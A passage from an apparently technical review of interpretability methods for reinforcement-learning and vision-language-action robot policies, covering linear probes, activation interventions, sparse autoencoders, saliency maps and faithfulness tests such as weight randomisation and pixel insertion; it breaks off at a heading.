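The randomised policies score higher than their non-randomised equivalents in all 16 comparisons, with the largest difference for the Jaco with proprioception. A score of $L$ corresponds to a typical own-scene share of $e^{-L}$. With randomisation, about 25% of a point's near neighbours in the LSTM layer (weighted by nearness) therefore come from its own scene, compared with about 52% without it. In the second convolutional layer, the shares are 57% and 92%. Scores also mostly rise with depth, which is consistent with later layers discarding visual differences.

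Dai and colleagues conclude that randomisation makes the policies largely invariant to irrelevant visual changes, rather than giving them different strategies for different scenes. Their plots and success rates show why overlap in activity between scenes can't establish this alone. In the plots for the Jaco policies with proprioception, activity from the moved-camera scene typically overlaps with activity from the standard scene, while activity from the scenes with noise and dimmer light overlaps least. Yet the randomised policies reach far fewer targets with the camera moved than with noise.

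This is probably because a picture from a moved camera resembles an ordinary picture with the arm and target somewhere else. The activity then falls among the ordinary points, and the arm goes to the wrong place. The same could explain why activity with the red cube overlaps with the standard scene for the non-randomised policies too, although the cube makes them miss most of the targets. If these policies respond to the cube as if it were the target, their activity should be quite ordinary. Overlap can therefore mean either that a layer does not respond to a change or that it responds as it would to something familiar.

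A linear probe could help tell whether the hidden layers are invariant to the cube or confuse it with the target. The researcher would fit the probe to target positions in the standard scene, then apply it unchanged to the scene with the cube. Predictions that stay on the target would indicate invariance, while predictions that move to the cube would indicate confusion.

A layer with constant activity would show complete overlap but be useless for reaching, so the overlap score has to be weighed against how much information about the target the layer still contains. A two-dimensional projection can also hide a difference that exists in the full activity. The caption gives the temperature as 0, which can't be right because the formula divides by it, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact scores.

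### Positions inside larger robot policies

The best recent evidence on probe error comes from vision-language-action models, most of which learn by imitation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied MolmoBot, in which a backbone processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action expert combines the backbone's activity with the joint readings to generate movements. The researchers moved the simulated arm and the target to many positions, fitted ridge probes, and tested the probes in houses not used for fitting.

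The backbone receives no joint readings, so it has to infer positions from the images. Probes on the backbone recovered the end effector's position with an $R^2$ of 0.92 and the target's with an $R^2$ of 0.75. The error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper. Using more than three independent directions of activity did not improve the predictions, as expected for a position in three-dimensional space. The action expert also encodes both positions in three directions, but this is less surprising for the end effector, because the joint readings determine its position.

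The backbone encodes the distance between the gripper and the target in two almost perpendicular sets of directions. One set covers distances of 15 to 70 cm, with an error of about 3.6 cm, and the other covers distances below 15 cm, with an error of about 1.3 cm. A single probe across the whole range did worse than separate ones. The researchers suggest that a policy has to tolerate noise during the approach but needs precision for the grasp. The Fetch and Jaco policies may never have developed a finer encoding for short distances, because their episodes ended 10 cm from the target's centre and didn't require that precision.

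Probes can also detect something that is only correlated with the intended quantity. A probe for whether MolmoBot's gripper was touching the object was right 91.3% of the time, but contact tends to occur at a particular stage of a task, so the probe might have been detecting the stage. When the researchers moved the object to cause an early touch or a slip, the probe still performed well above chance, which makes that explanation less likely.

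Bhardwaj and colleagues probed the model π0.5 for progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining. They fitted the probe only to successful demonstrations and raised an alarm when its estimate fell too far behind the usual schedule. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a failure scores higher than a success, was 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots.

A progress probe on the LSTM would largely duplicate the reaching policies' value output. That output is already a weighted sum of the LSTM's activity, and in a policy that is sure to succeed in $k$ more steps it should be close to $0.99^{k-1}$. The probe would also need a control for elapsed time, because an LSTM can encode how long an episode has lasted without encoding the arm's progress toward the target.

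### Information that doesn't determine the movement

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that a probe can read but that rarely decides the action. The researchers took simulated scenes in which a robot had learned to pick up one particular object and changed only the instruction, so that it named another object within reach. All four policies they tested still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%.

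The researchers fitted linear probes to two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Someone who saw only the probe results might have concluded that the policies understood which object to pick up.

The probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name was already part of the input. A near-perfect score therefore shows only that the name could still be read after processing, not that the model had connected it to an object in the image. The instructions did affect the policies' behavior, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the original tasks in these scenes from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can infer what to do from the scene. They also found that, after training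 on these tasks, activity in π0.5's middle layers grouped more by scene than by target, but they don't claim that this caused the failures.

A reaching policy could produce a similar mismatch. The invisible-robot test showed that the randomised Jaco policies with proprioception hardly need to see the arm. But the arm is visible in normal scenes, so a probe on their convolutional layers could probably estimate its position. An engineer who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that these policies depend on vision to locate the arm.

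### Changing the activity to test whether the policy uses it

To find out whether a policy uses the information, a researcher has to change it inside the network and watch the arm. The simplest intervention is to erase it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's directions, and $\bar{h}$ is the layer's average activity, the edited activity is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top (h - \bar{h})$$

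Erasure sets the part of the hidden layer that the probe reads to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. If the policy then misses the target, it may have needed that part. To support this conclusion, an equally large edit in random directions should do less harm. If the policy still succeeds, it may have used another copy of the information. In MolmoBot's backbone, erasing 32 directions for long distances reduced the $R^2$ of the long-distance probe from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the short-distance probe still had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

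A more specific intervention is to shift the information. The smallest change in activity that moves the probe's reading by $\Delta p$ is

$$\Delta h = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} \Delta p$$

For a reaching policy, $\Delta p$ could be 10 cm to the left. If the arm then reaches 10 cm further left, the policy almost certainly uses this information, because an edit that only disrupted the policy would not move the arm by the right amount in the right direction. Similarly, in the MolmoBot study, edits along the direction separating open from closed reversed the gripper command.

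Changing the scene can also help test whether the policy uses the information a probe reads. When the researchers froze MolmoBot's arm during a reach, the output of a probe for the task stage shifted towards "grasp", and the policy closed the gripper more often. The activity that the probe reads seems to depend on motion as well as on the actual stage. The result is consistent with the policy using that activity, but it is weaker evidence than an edit to the network because freezing the arm changes other activity too.

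### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of features from the activity itself, without labels. It is a second network that approximates each activity vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

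The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero. This is intended to make each direction correspond to one recognisable feature, even if individual units in the original network respond to a mixture of features.

Ahmed and colleagues applied this to three vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA. They trained a dictionary with four times as many features as the layer has units, then matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "object grasped" or "arm about to move down". They accepted a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, both on the runs used for naming and on new ones. For OpenVLA, the new runs included unfamiliar starting positions and a task not used to train the dictionary or choose the names. Some names passed this test, but none did when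 the same procedure was applied to individual neurons or to an untrained copy of the model.

Researchers tested whether OpenVLA uses these features by holding one at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Raising other features or random activation directions barely moved the arm. These results are much stronger evidence that OpenVLA uses the features than their names alone.

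In π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the feature's axis but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for movement along $+x$ reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while raising random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with the directions of supervised probes and attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

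A small invented network shows how a perfect probe can have the wrong sign as an intervention. Suppose $t$ is the target's position, $n$ is an irrelevant disturbance such as lighting, and two units have the activities

$$h_1 = 2t + n, \qquad h_2 = t + n$$

In the invented network, the probe $h_1 - h_2$ recovers $t$ exactly. If the policy's movement is $h_1 + 2h_2 = 4t + 3n$, moving the target to the right also moves the arm to the right. But adding 0.5 to $h_1$ and subtracting 0.5 from $h_2$, which raises the probe's reading by 1, changes the movement by $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the arm moves left. The probe's direction cancels the disturbance, but moving a real target changes the activity in a different direction. A safer edit copies the change in activity between two recorded frames that differ only in the target's position. Here, that change is 2 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$ per unit of $t$,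 which moves the arm the right way.

Sparse autoencoders carry a further risk because they never reconstruct a layer's activity exactly. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced a layer's activity with its reconstruction and let the robot continue. In one OpenVLA layer, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet success fell from 68% to 0%. The best of the four layers they tried kept 34.8%. π0.5 stayed above 95% in every layer tested. The researchers think OpenVLA is more fragile because it chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete values, so small errors can change the choice and accumulate over successive steps.

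They avoid this problem by adding only the intended change to the original activity. If $\beta$ is the factor by which they scale feature $i$, the edit is

$$h' = h + (\beta - 1)\,\alpha_i u_i$$

Any activity the autoencoder failed to reconstruct then stays unchanged. The reaching policies also choose among discrete values, though only five per output, so anyone who trains an autoencoder on their hidden activity should first check that the policies still reach their targets when the reconstruction replaces the original activity.

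### Probing a small reaching network

For the Fetch and Jaco policies, linear probes look like a better starting point than sparse autoencoders. The important quantities are known in advance, the simulator supplies their exact values, and there are only four hidden layers to examine. A target's position is continuous and has two or three dimensions, while an autoencoder feature is a single direction that is usually inactive. An autoencoder might therefore use a separate feature for each patch of the table, whereas a probe could decode positions across the whole table with a few weights per unit. An autoencoder would be more useful for finding something unexpected, such as a feature that responds to a particular table texture.

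On the Fetch, probing for the displacement from the gripper to the target, as well as for their two positions, would be useful because the policy could work from the displacement alone. If a linear probe recovers the displacement to within 3 cm but the target's position only to within 8 cm, the layer probably represents the target relative to the gripper. A reverse test for layers that represent the two positions separately doesn't work, because a linear probe can get the displacement by subtracting one position from the other.

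Probes could also help answer the question about memory that the ablations left open. A researcher could remove the target from the image partway through a reach and continue to read its position from the LSTM. In the randomised policies, which depend on a changing memory state, an accurate reading several steps later would suggest that the state holds the target's last position. The same test should be run on the untrained LSTM, since random recurrent weights can also preserve a trace. If the policy uses the stored position, shifting it while the target is hidden should make the arm reach towards the shifted position. In the non-randomised policies, which do nearly as well with a constant state, a probe might find the same information, but shifting it might have hardly any effect.

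## Why do explanation methods built for classifiers fall short for a moving arm?

A saliency map describes how a network responds to one input. An image classifier labels each photograph once, and the label doesn't affect the next photograph, so that covers the whole task. A reaching policy acts repeatedly in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the camera and joint sensors record next. The Fetch and Jaco policies choose a movement 6.67 times a second, for three directions or six joints at once, and carry a memory state from each step to the next.

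Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that interpretable machine learning methods focus on one-shot decisions. In *REACT*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024) also contrast reinforcement learning with static tasks such as classification, and consider its policies inherently hard to visualise.

Multiple outputs are the easiest of these differences to handle, because a researcher can choose one output or combine several before computing a map. The closed loop is harder, because an input's effect on the next movement can differ greatly from its effect on the whole reach.

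### A brief error and a lasting one

An invented arm illustrates the problem. It moves along a line, and at each step it covers half the distance to where it perceives the target. If $x_t$ is the arm's position relative to the true target and $e_t$ is the error in the perceived position, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_t - x_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}e_t$$

Suppose an arm halves its distance to where the target appears to be at every step. The arm is at the target when something in the image makes the target appear 10 cm too far to the right, so it moves 5 cm to the right. If the error lasts for only that step, the arm is 0.16 cm from the target five steps later. If the error recurs at every step, the arm ends up 10 cm off.

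| Steps since the error began | Displacement if the error lasts one step | Displacement if the error continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 cm | 5.00 cm |
| 2 | 2.50 cm | 7.50 cm |
| 3 | 1.25 cm | 8.75 cm |
| 6 | 0.16 cm | 9.84 cm |

Suppose a researcher makes an occlusion map of the frame where the error first appears, and covering the responsible region removes the error. The next movement changes by 5 cm in both cases, so the region gets the same score. A region can therefore have high saliency even if the outcome of the reach doesn't depend on it.

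A small lasting error can also matter more than a large brief one. An error of 2 cm at every step changes the first movement by only 1 cm, a fifth as much as the brief 10 cm error does. A saliency score based on squared distance, like that of Greydanus and colleagues, would be 25 times lower for the small error. But after three steps, the small error has displaced the arm by 1.75 cm, compared with 1.25 cm left from the brief one, and the arm stays almost 2 cm off for as long as the error continues.

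The strength of the arm's response complicates comparisons between policies. A 10 cm error in the perceived distance would change the next movement by 5 cm if the arm covered half that distance at each step, but by only 1 cm if it covered a tenth. If the error recurred at every step, the arm would end up 10 cm off in both cases. A slow policy could therefore have a much fainter saliency map than a fast one and be just as inaccurate.

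Errors that change direction partly cancel out. If the target appears 10 cm too far to the right and 10 cm too far to the left on alternate steps, the invented arm settles into a swing of only 3.3 cm either way. This may help explain why Dai and colleagues' Jaco policies with proprioception, randomisation or both reached fewer targets when the camera was moved than when pixel noise was added. A moved camera shifts every frame the same way, whereas noise varies between frames if the simulator generates it afresh each time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two disturbances may not have been equally severe.

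The direction of an error also affects whether the policy earns its reward. In that study, an episode ended when the end effector came within 10 cm of the target. If the invented arm started 40 cm to the left and always aimed 10 cm short, it would approach the 10 cm boundary without crossing it. If it always aimed 10 cm too far, it would be 2.5 cm from the target after two steps and would count as successful. A saliency score based on the size of the change is the same in both cases.

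### When later steps do not correct the error

The invented arm recovers from a brief error because it locates the target afresh at every step. A policy with memory may recover more slowly. Suppose the arm steers by a running estimate of the target's position, weighted 80% to the previous estimate and 20% to the current image. A 10 cm error in one frame then shifts the estimate by 2 cm and the next movement by only 1 cm. But the estimate recovers slowly, and five steps later the arm is still 0.8 cm off. Compared with the arm without memory, the error's saliency is five times lower, but its effect after those five steps is about five times larger.

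In an extreme case, a policy could store the target's position from the first frame and ignore the target afterwards. Covering the target in that frame could spoil the whole reach, but the maps of all later frames would not highlight the target. The randomised Fetch and Jaco policies are the most likely to have this problem, because they miss many more targets when their memory state is held constant.

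Later steps can even make an error worse. Suppose the target and a cube are both red, and the policy steers towards whichever is nearer to the gripper. If the gripper is about halfway between them, a brief disturbance may push it closer to the cube, and every further step then takes the arm away from the target. The same disturbance would do no harm if the gripper were already close to the target.

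A map of a single frame can't distinguish these cases. The researcher has to let the arm continue and see where it ends up.

### Choosing which reaches to examine

Recordings of whole reaches include the effects of feedback and memory, but most recordings of a good policy show ordinary successes. REACT, the method of Altmann and colleagues, searches for starting states that make a trained policy behave in varied ways. It works as follows:

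1. Choose random starting states, encode each as a string of bits, and run the policy from each one.
2. Score each trajectory by how much it differs from the others.
3. Create new starting states by combining the strings of high-scoring states and by flipping random bits.
4. Run the policy from the new states and keep the highest-scoring states, old or new.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of generations.

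The score of a trajectory $\tau$ in a set $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau, \mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau, \mathcal{T}) + \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_2$$

The global diversity $D_g$ is the distance from the trajectory to the most similar other trajectory, divided by the greatest possible distance between two states. The local diversity $D_l$ measures how many different positions the trajectory visits, and the certainty $C$ is the average probability the policy assigned to the actions it took. The second term is large when no other trajectory has a similar combination of local diversity and certainty. The score does not include reward, so REACT looks for unusual behaviour, whether it succeeds or fails.

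Altmann and colleagues applied REACT to FetchReach, where the policy receives coordinates instead of camera images. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the policy loses a point for each step the gripper is more than 0.05 simulator units from the target. During training, the gripper always started in the centre of the workspace. REACT varied the starting positions of both the gripper and the target and produced 30 trajectories for each policy after 1,000 generations.

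The REACT paper compares policies trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the training set-up, the average returns were about −1.8, −1.7 and −1.6, so longer training seemed to help slightly. Random starting states revealed no informative differences in return. In REACT's trajectories, however, returns varied more and had a lower median after longer training. The policy with the least training reached the target fastest but made the most unnecessary movement, while the others were slower and more precise. REACT also produced an outlying trajectory from the 3-million-step policy, which the paper considers a flaw in that policy.

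They suggest that the longer-trained policies had overfitted to the training set-up. But REACT selects different starting states for each policy, and an arm that starts further from its target usually loses more points, however good the policy is. The starting states could therefore explain some of the difference. Running all three policies from the same combined set of states would show how much.

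A follow-up study, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used different FetchReach policies and kept the target in the centre, so that only the gripper's starting position varied. It compared sets of trajectories using a measure called fidelity:

$$S = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{|\tau|}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} |t|}\,\big|\bar{R} - r_\tau\big|, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} |r_\tau|$$

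Here $r_\tau$ is the return of a trajectory, $|\tau|$ is its length and $n$ is the number of trajectories. Fidelity is meant to measure how much of the policy's behaviour the set covers. It differs from faithfulness, which isn't in doubt here because the policy itself produced the trajectories. The table compares REACT with random starting states and with a search that maximised fidelity directly.

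| Training steps | Random starts | REACT | Search for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.106 | 0.842 | 0.336 |
| 100,000 | 1.681 | 1.373 | 2.487 |
| 150,000 | 0.173 | 0.137 | 0.249 |

REACT did clearly better than random starts only for the least trained policy. After 150,000 steps, the policy reached the target reliably from a wide range of positions, so its return varied little. REACT's trajectories still covered noticeably more of the workspace.

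The fidelity formula averages the absolute values of the returns but compares that average with the signed returns, which are never positive in FetchReach. Two identical reaches with a return of −2 would have a fidelity of $|2 - (-2)| = 4$, even though they don't vary. If the researchers used the formula in this form, high fidelity may reflect poor reaches more than varied ones.

REACT can find reaches that need explaining, but it doesn't identify which input caused them. Both studies also rely on computed measures, which can't show whether the chosen trajectories help a person understand the policy.

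### Do people learn more from selected moments or from saliency maps?

Huber and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on people, using three agents they had trained to play the video game Pacman. One agent received the game's normal rewards, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received the normal rewards and an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, watched short videos of the agents. Each video showed five moments, along with the ten states before and after each one. For half of the participants, an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose moments when the agent's decision mattered most. It measured the importance of a state $s$ as the gap between the expected returns of the two best actions:

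$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

To keep the selection varied, it skipped moments that closely resembled ones it had already chosen. The other participants saw moments picked at random from recorded play. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the video, which made four groups of 33 or 34 people.

Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and gained or lost points for each choice. They also compared the agents in pairs, picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, and received a small payment for each correct answer.

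| Video | Score for choosing objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Guessing would get 50% of the comparisons right, so showing random moments alone hardly helped with that task. Showing important moments instead of random ones significantly improved both scores when there were no saliency maps, but only the score for choosing objects when there were.

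Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. Among people who saw random moments, the score for choosing objects was lower with maps than without, but the researchers tested only for an improvement. The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words. Among people who saw important moments, the average score for these descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.088$).

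Participants rarely mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency covered many areas, even though it had not yet learned which information was important. Huber and colleagues suggest that saliency maps are easier to understand for classifiers because people only have to identify the objects that contributed to the label. For an agent, people also have to work out how the highlighted region affects a long sequence of decisions. This is difficult even for the invented arm, which has only one number to control.

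Among the 17 participants with more AI experience who watched the comparison videos, those who saw maps did better at comparing agents, but each group had only four or five of these participants. The study also used just one saliency method. In the researchers' own checks, its maps depended little on the network's fully connected layers and did not distinguish between actions, so a better method might help people more.

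The importance measure would need to change for a robot arm. Moving a joint at full speed and at half speed in the same direction often leads to similar returns, so the gap between the two best actions could be tiny even when moving the other way would make the reach fail. An earlier version of HIGHLIGHTS compared the best action with the worst, which would avoid this problem. Huber and colleagues abandoned that version because their agents rarely used some actions and might have had unreliable estimates for them. The Fetch and Jaco policies also have no Q-values, so a researcher would have to estimate each action's return by trying it in the simulator.

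### Following saliency through training

Instead of explaining one frame, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages saliency over 50 inputs and tracks the average as training progresses. The study first divides the inputs into objects, such as the ball in a video game or the set of joint readings. It then uses relevance propagation to calculate each object's share, which it calls attention, although this has nothing to do with attention mechanisms. For an object $o$, the attention is

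$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, and $S$ is the set of units in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output's relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel or reading $p$ to that unit. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the attention an object receives must come from changes in the network's weights.

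The study applied this to four Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely during parts of training but hardly affected the others. Recolouring the score display and the wall affected none of the agents. The colour changes therefore did harm only where attention was high.

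In a custom version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents still gave that ball some attention. When they could hit only one ball, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. These results are better evidence for saliency than Dai and colleagues' comparisons by eye, because the study averaged over many inputs and agents and measured the related behaviour. However, the average leaves out what happens after each input, so it can't distinguish an error that always pushes the arm to the right from one that alternates between left and right.

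The study also includes a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints, controlled by a policy that was trained with PPO and received both camera images and proprioception. In one task, the arm had to reach for a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose early in training, when most of the reward came from moving towards the joystick. Attention to the image increased later, when the agents began to earn rewards for parking. These changes occurred over training, whereas Kim and Choi measured changes in relevance during a single reach.

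In the other task, the arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a screen. Proprioception received more attention than the image. This makes sense because the buttons never moved, so the policy could choose a button from the screen and reach it using only the joint readings. To test whether the policy had overfitted to the fixed positions, the researchers trained more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. Attention on the buttons was significantly higher in these agents.

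The study cites this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to proprioception. But the agents trained with moving buttons had an average score of only −4.5, compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. The higher attention to the buttons in the low-scoring agents therefore doesn't show that they had learned to use vision successfully. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it still reached for the old positions.

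## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful to the policy?

A saliency map can look convincing but misrepresent the policy, and there is no correct map to compare it with, so researchers test maps indirectly. They randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes. They also add or remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and measure how the output changes. They can also change the scene and check whether the policy responds as they would expect from the map.

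### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency method is useless for debugging unless its maps depend on those weights. In their example, the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the gradient $(w_1, w_2)$, so the explanation changes whenever the weights do.

The test by Adebayo and colleagues replaces the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and draws a new saliency map after each step. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they measured the similarity of the maps in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixels. Maps made with Guided Backpropagation did not depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared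 such maps to edge detection, which finds the outlines in an image without training. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, a faulty method that swapped the two inputs and reported $(w_2, w_1)$ would pass, because its explanation would change with the weights, but it would credit each input with the other's influence.

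A failed sanity check can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. In a standard reaching scene, covering the bright red target would probably change the output of an untrained network as well as a trained one, so their maps could look alike even if both were faithful. The 2021 study put several objects in each image and trained separate networks to classify different ones, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A researcher could similarly train one policy to reach a red sphere and another to reach a blue cube in the same scenes, then check whether their maps differ.

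### Inserting and deleting pixels

An insertion test starts with an image in which every pixel has been replaced by a filler, such as black. It restores the real pixels in groups, the most salient first, and records the output for the original action after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the score is the average output:

$$\text{insertion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F^c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

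Insertion restores pixels starting with the most salient, so a good saliency map should restore the important ones early and get a high score. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a good map gets a low score.

For example, suppose an image has four regions: target, arm, cube and table. The logit for the right movement is 2 if only the target and neither the arm nor other relevant regions are visible, 3 if the arm is visible too, and 0 without the target. Revealing the regions one at a time in the order listed gives outputs of 2, 3, 3 and 3, so a map that ranks them in that order gets an average score of 2.75. The opposite ranking gives 0, 0, 0 and 3, for a score of 0.75.

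The test can show that the target's pixels matter but not why. The better map would score 2.75 whether the policy recognised the target by its colour or its shape. As with a black baseline, most of the partly restored images are unlike anything in training.

### A benchmark on game-playing agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight randomisation and insertion tests to four DQN agents, each trained on a different Atari game. They used 1,000 states per game for each test and compared five methods: occlusion with a plain square, the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. RISE covers many random parts of the image at once and averages the results. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple model to the effect of removing them.

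Most of the methods passed the weight test, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but measuring only the chosen action's output, instead of the distance between all the outputs, largely solved the problem. LIME did badly on one similarity measure, probably because its segments have the same edges whatever the weights are.

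An occlusion map based on the distance over all outputs can miss a change in a reaching policy. Swapping the output weights for "left" and "right" makes the arm move the wrong way, but covering any given region still changes the logits by the same distance as before the swap. The map therefore stays the same, whereas a map for "left" alone would change. Dai and colleagues also used a distance over all the logits, so their occlusion maps may share this weakness. Randomising the output layers of their policies would show how much it matters.

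No method did best overall on the insertion test. A DQN agent's Q-value combines the value of the situation with the merit of the action, so Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the situation. They used two fillers, black and random noise. The table lists the method with the highest average score in the main comparison.

| Game | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
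|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | RISE |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | a random map |
| Space Invaders | LIME | RISE | SARFA | a random map |

Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of the situation. But the ranking depends heavily on the filler that replaces the removed parts of the image. Occlusion with black squares did well when the test also used black, and poorly when it used noise. Occlusion with grey squares had the highest Q-value score under noise in three of the four games, but under black it scored about the same as a random map. The test therefore partly measures whether the method and the test remove information in the same way.

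The researchers had also tuned the methods on the insertion test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, so the scores are probably inflated. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how these methods make their maps. *Saliency-R1* (2026), a study of vision-language models, still reports both insertion and deletion, but adds noise to the foreground or the background as a further check.

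### How researchers use saliency maps

Neither test checks what people infer from a map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined those inferences in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers that cited the original work on four types of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents, all concerning Atari games, in 11 of the papers.

| Map type | How it scores the image | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
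|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | gradient of the logits | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | blurs small regions | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | masks whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | uses the weights of an attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |

All 46 claims treated the salient regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game; for the other two, it came from changing what the agent saw.

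Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims can't be refuted. One such claim was that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it's unclear what experiment could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" it. They recommend writing every claim in this form: a given object is salient, so the agent has learned a given representation, which results in a given behaviour.

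"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests claims drawn from saliency maps by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image. Blurring pixels, by contrast, can produce images the game would never draw. The paper also warns against "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change more than intended. The invisible-robot test comes close to this.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

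Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents trained with the A2C algorithm, using Jacobian, perturbation and object maps.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where an agent can score highly by opening a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. The tunnel was salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel grew weaker to the left and stronger to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, so the tunnel alone could not explain it.

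In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes all affected the agent's rewards, by different amounts, but saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern over time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

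This result counts only partly against saliency maps, because they correctly marked the score as something the agent responded to. They could not show how the agent used the score or how much a particular change to it would harm the agent's performance.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in Amidar. In 1,000 ordinary frames, one of the five enemies was more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028. Something else that varied with distance in normal play probably produced the original correlation.

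Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be used to explore an agent's behaviour but can't explain it by themselves. The evidence supports this, although the tunnel and enemy tests measured only how the saliency changed. A more direct test of the tunnel claim would have measured where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at every tunnel but depend less on visual information about tunnels in some positions, so the saliency would change even though the claim was true.

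### The case for saliency maps

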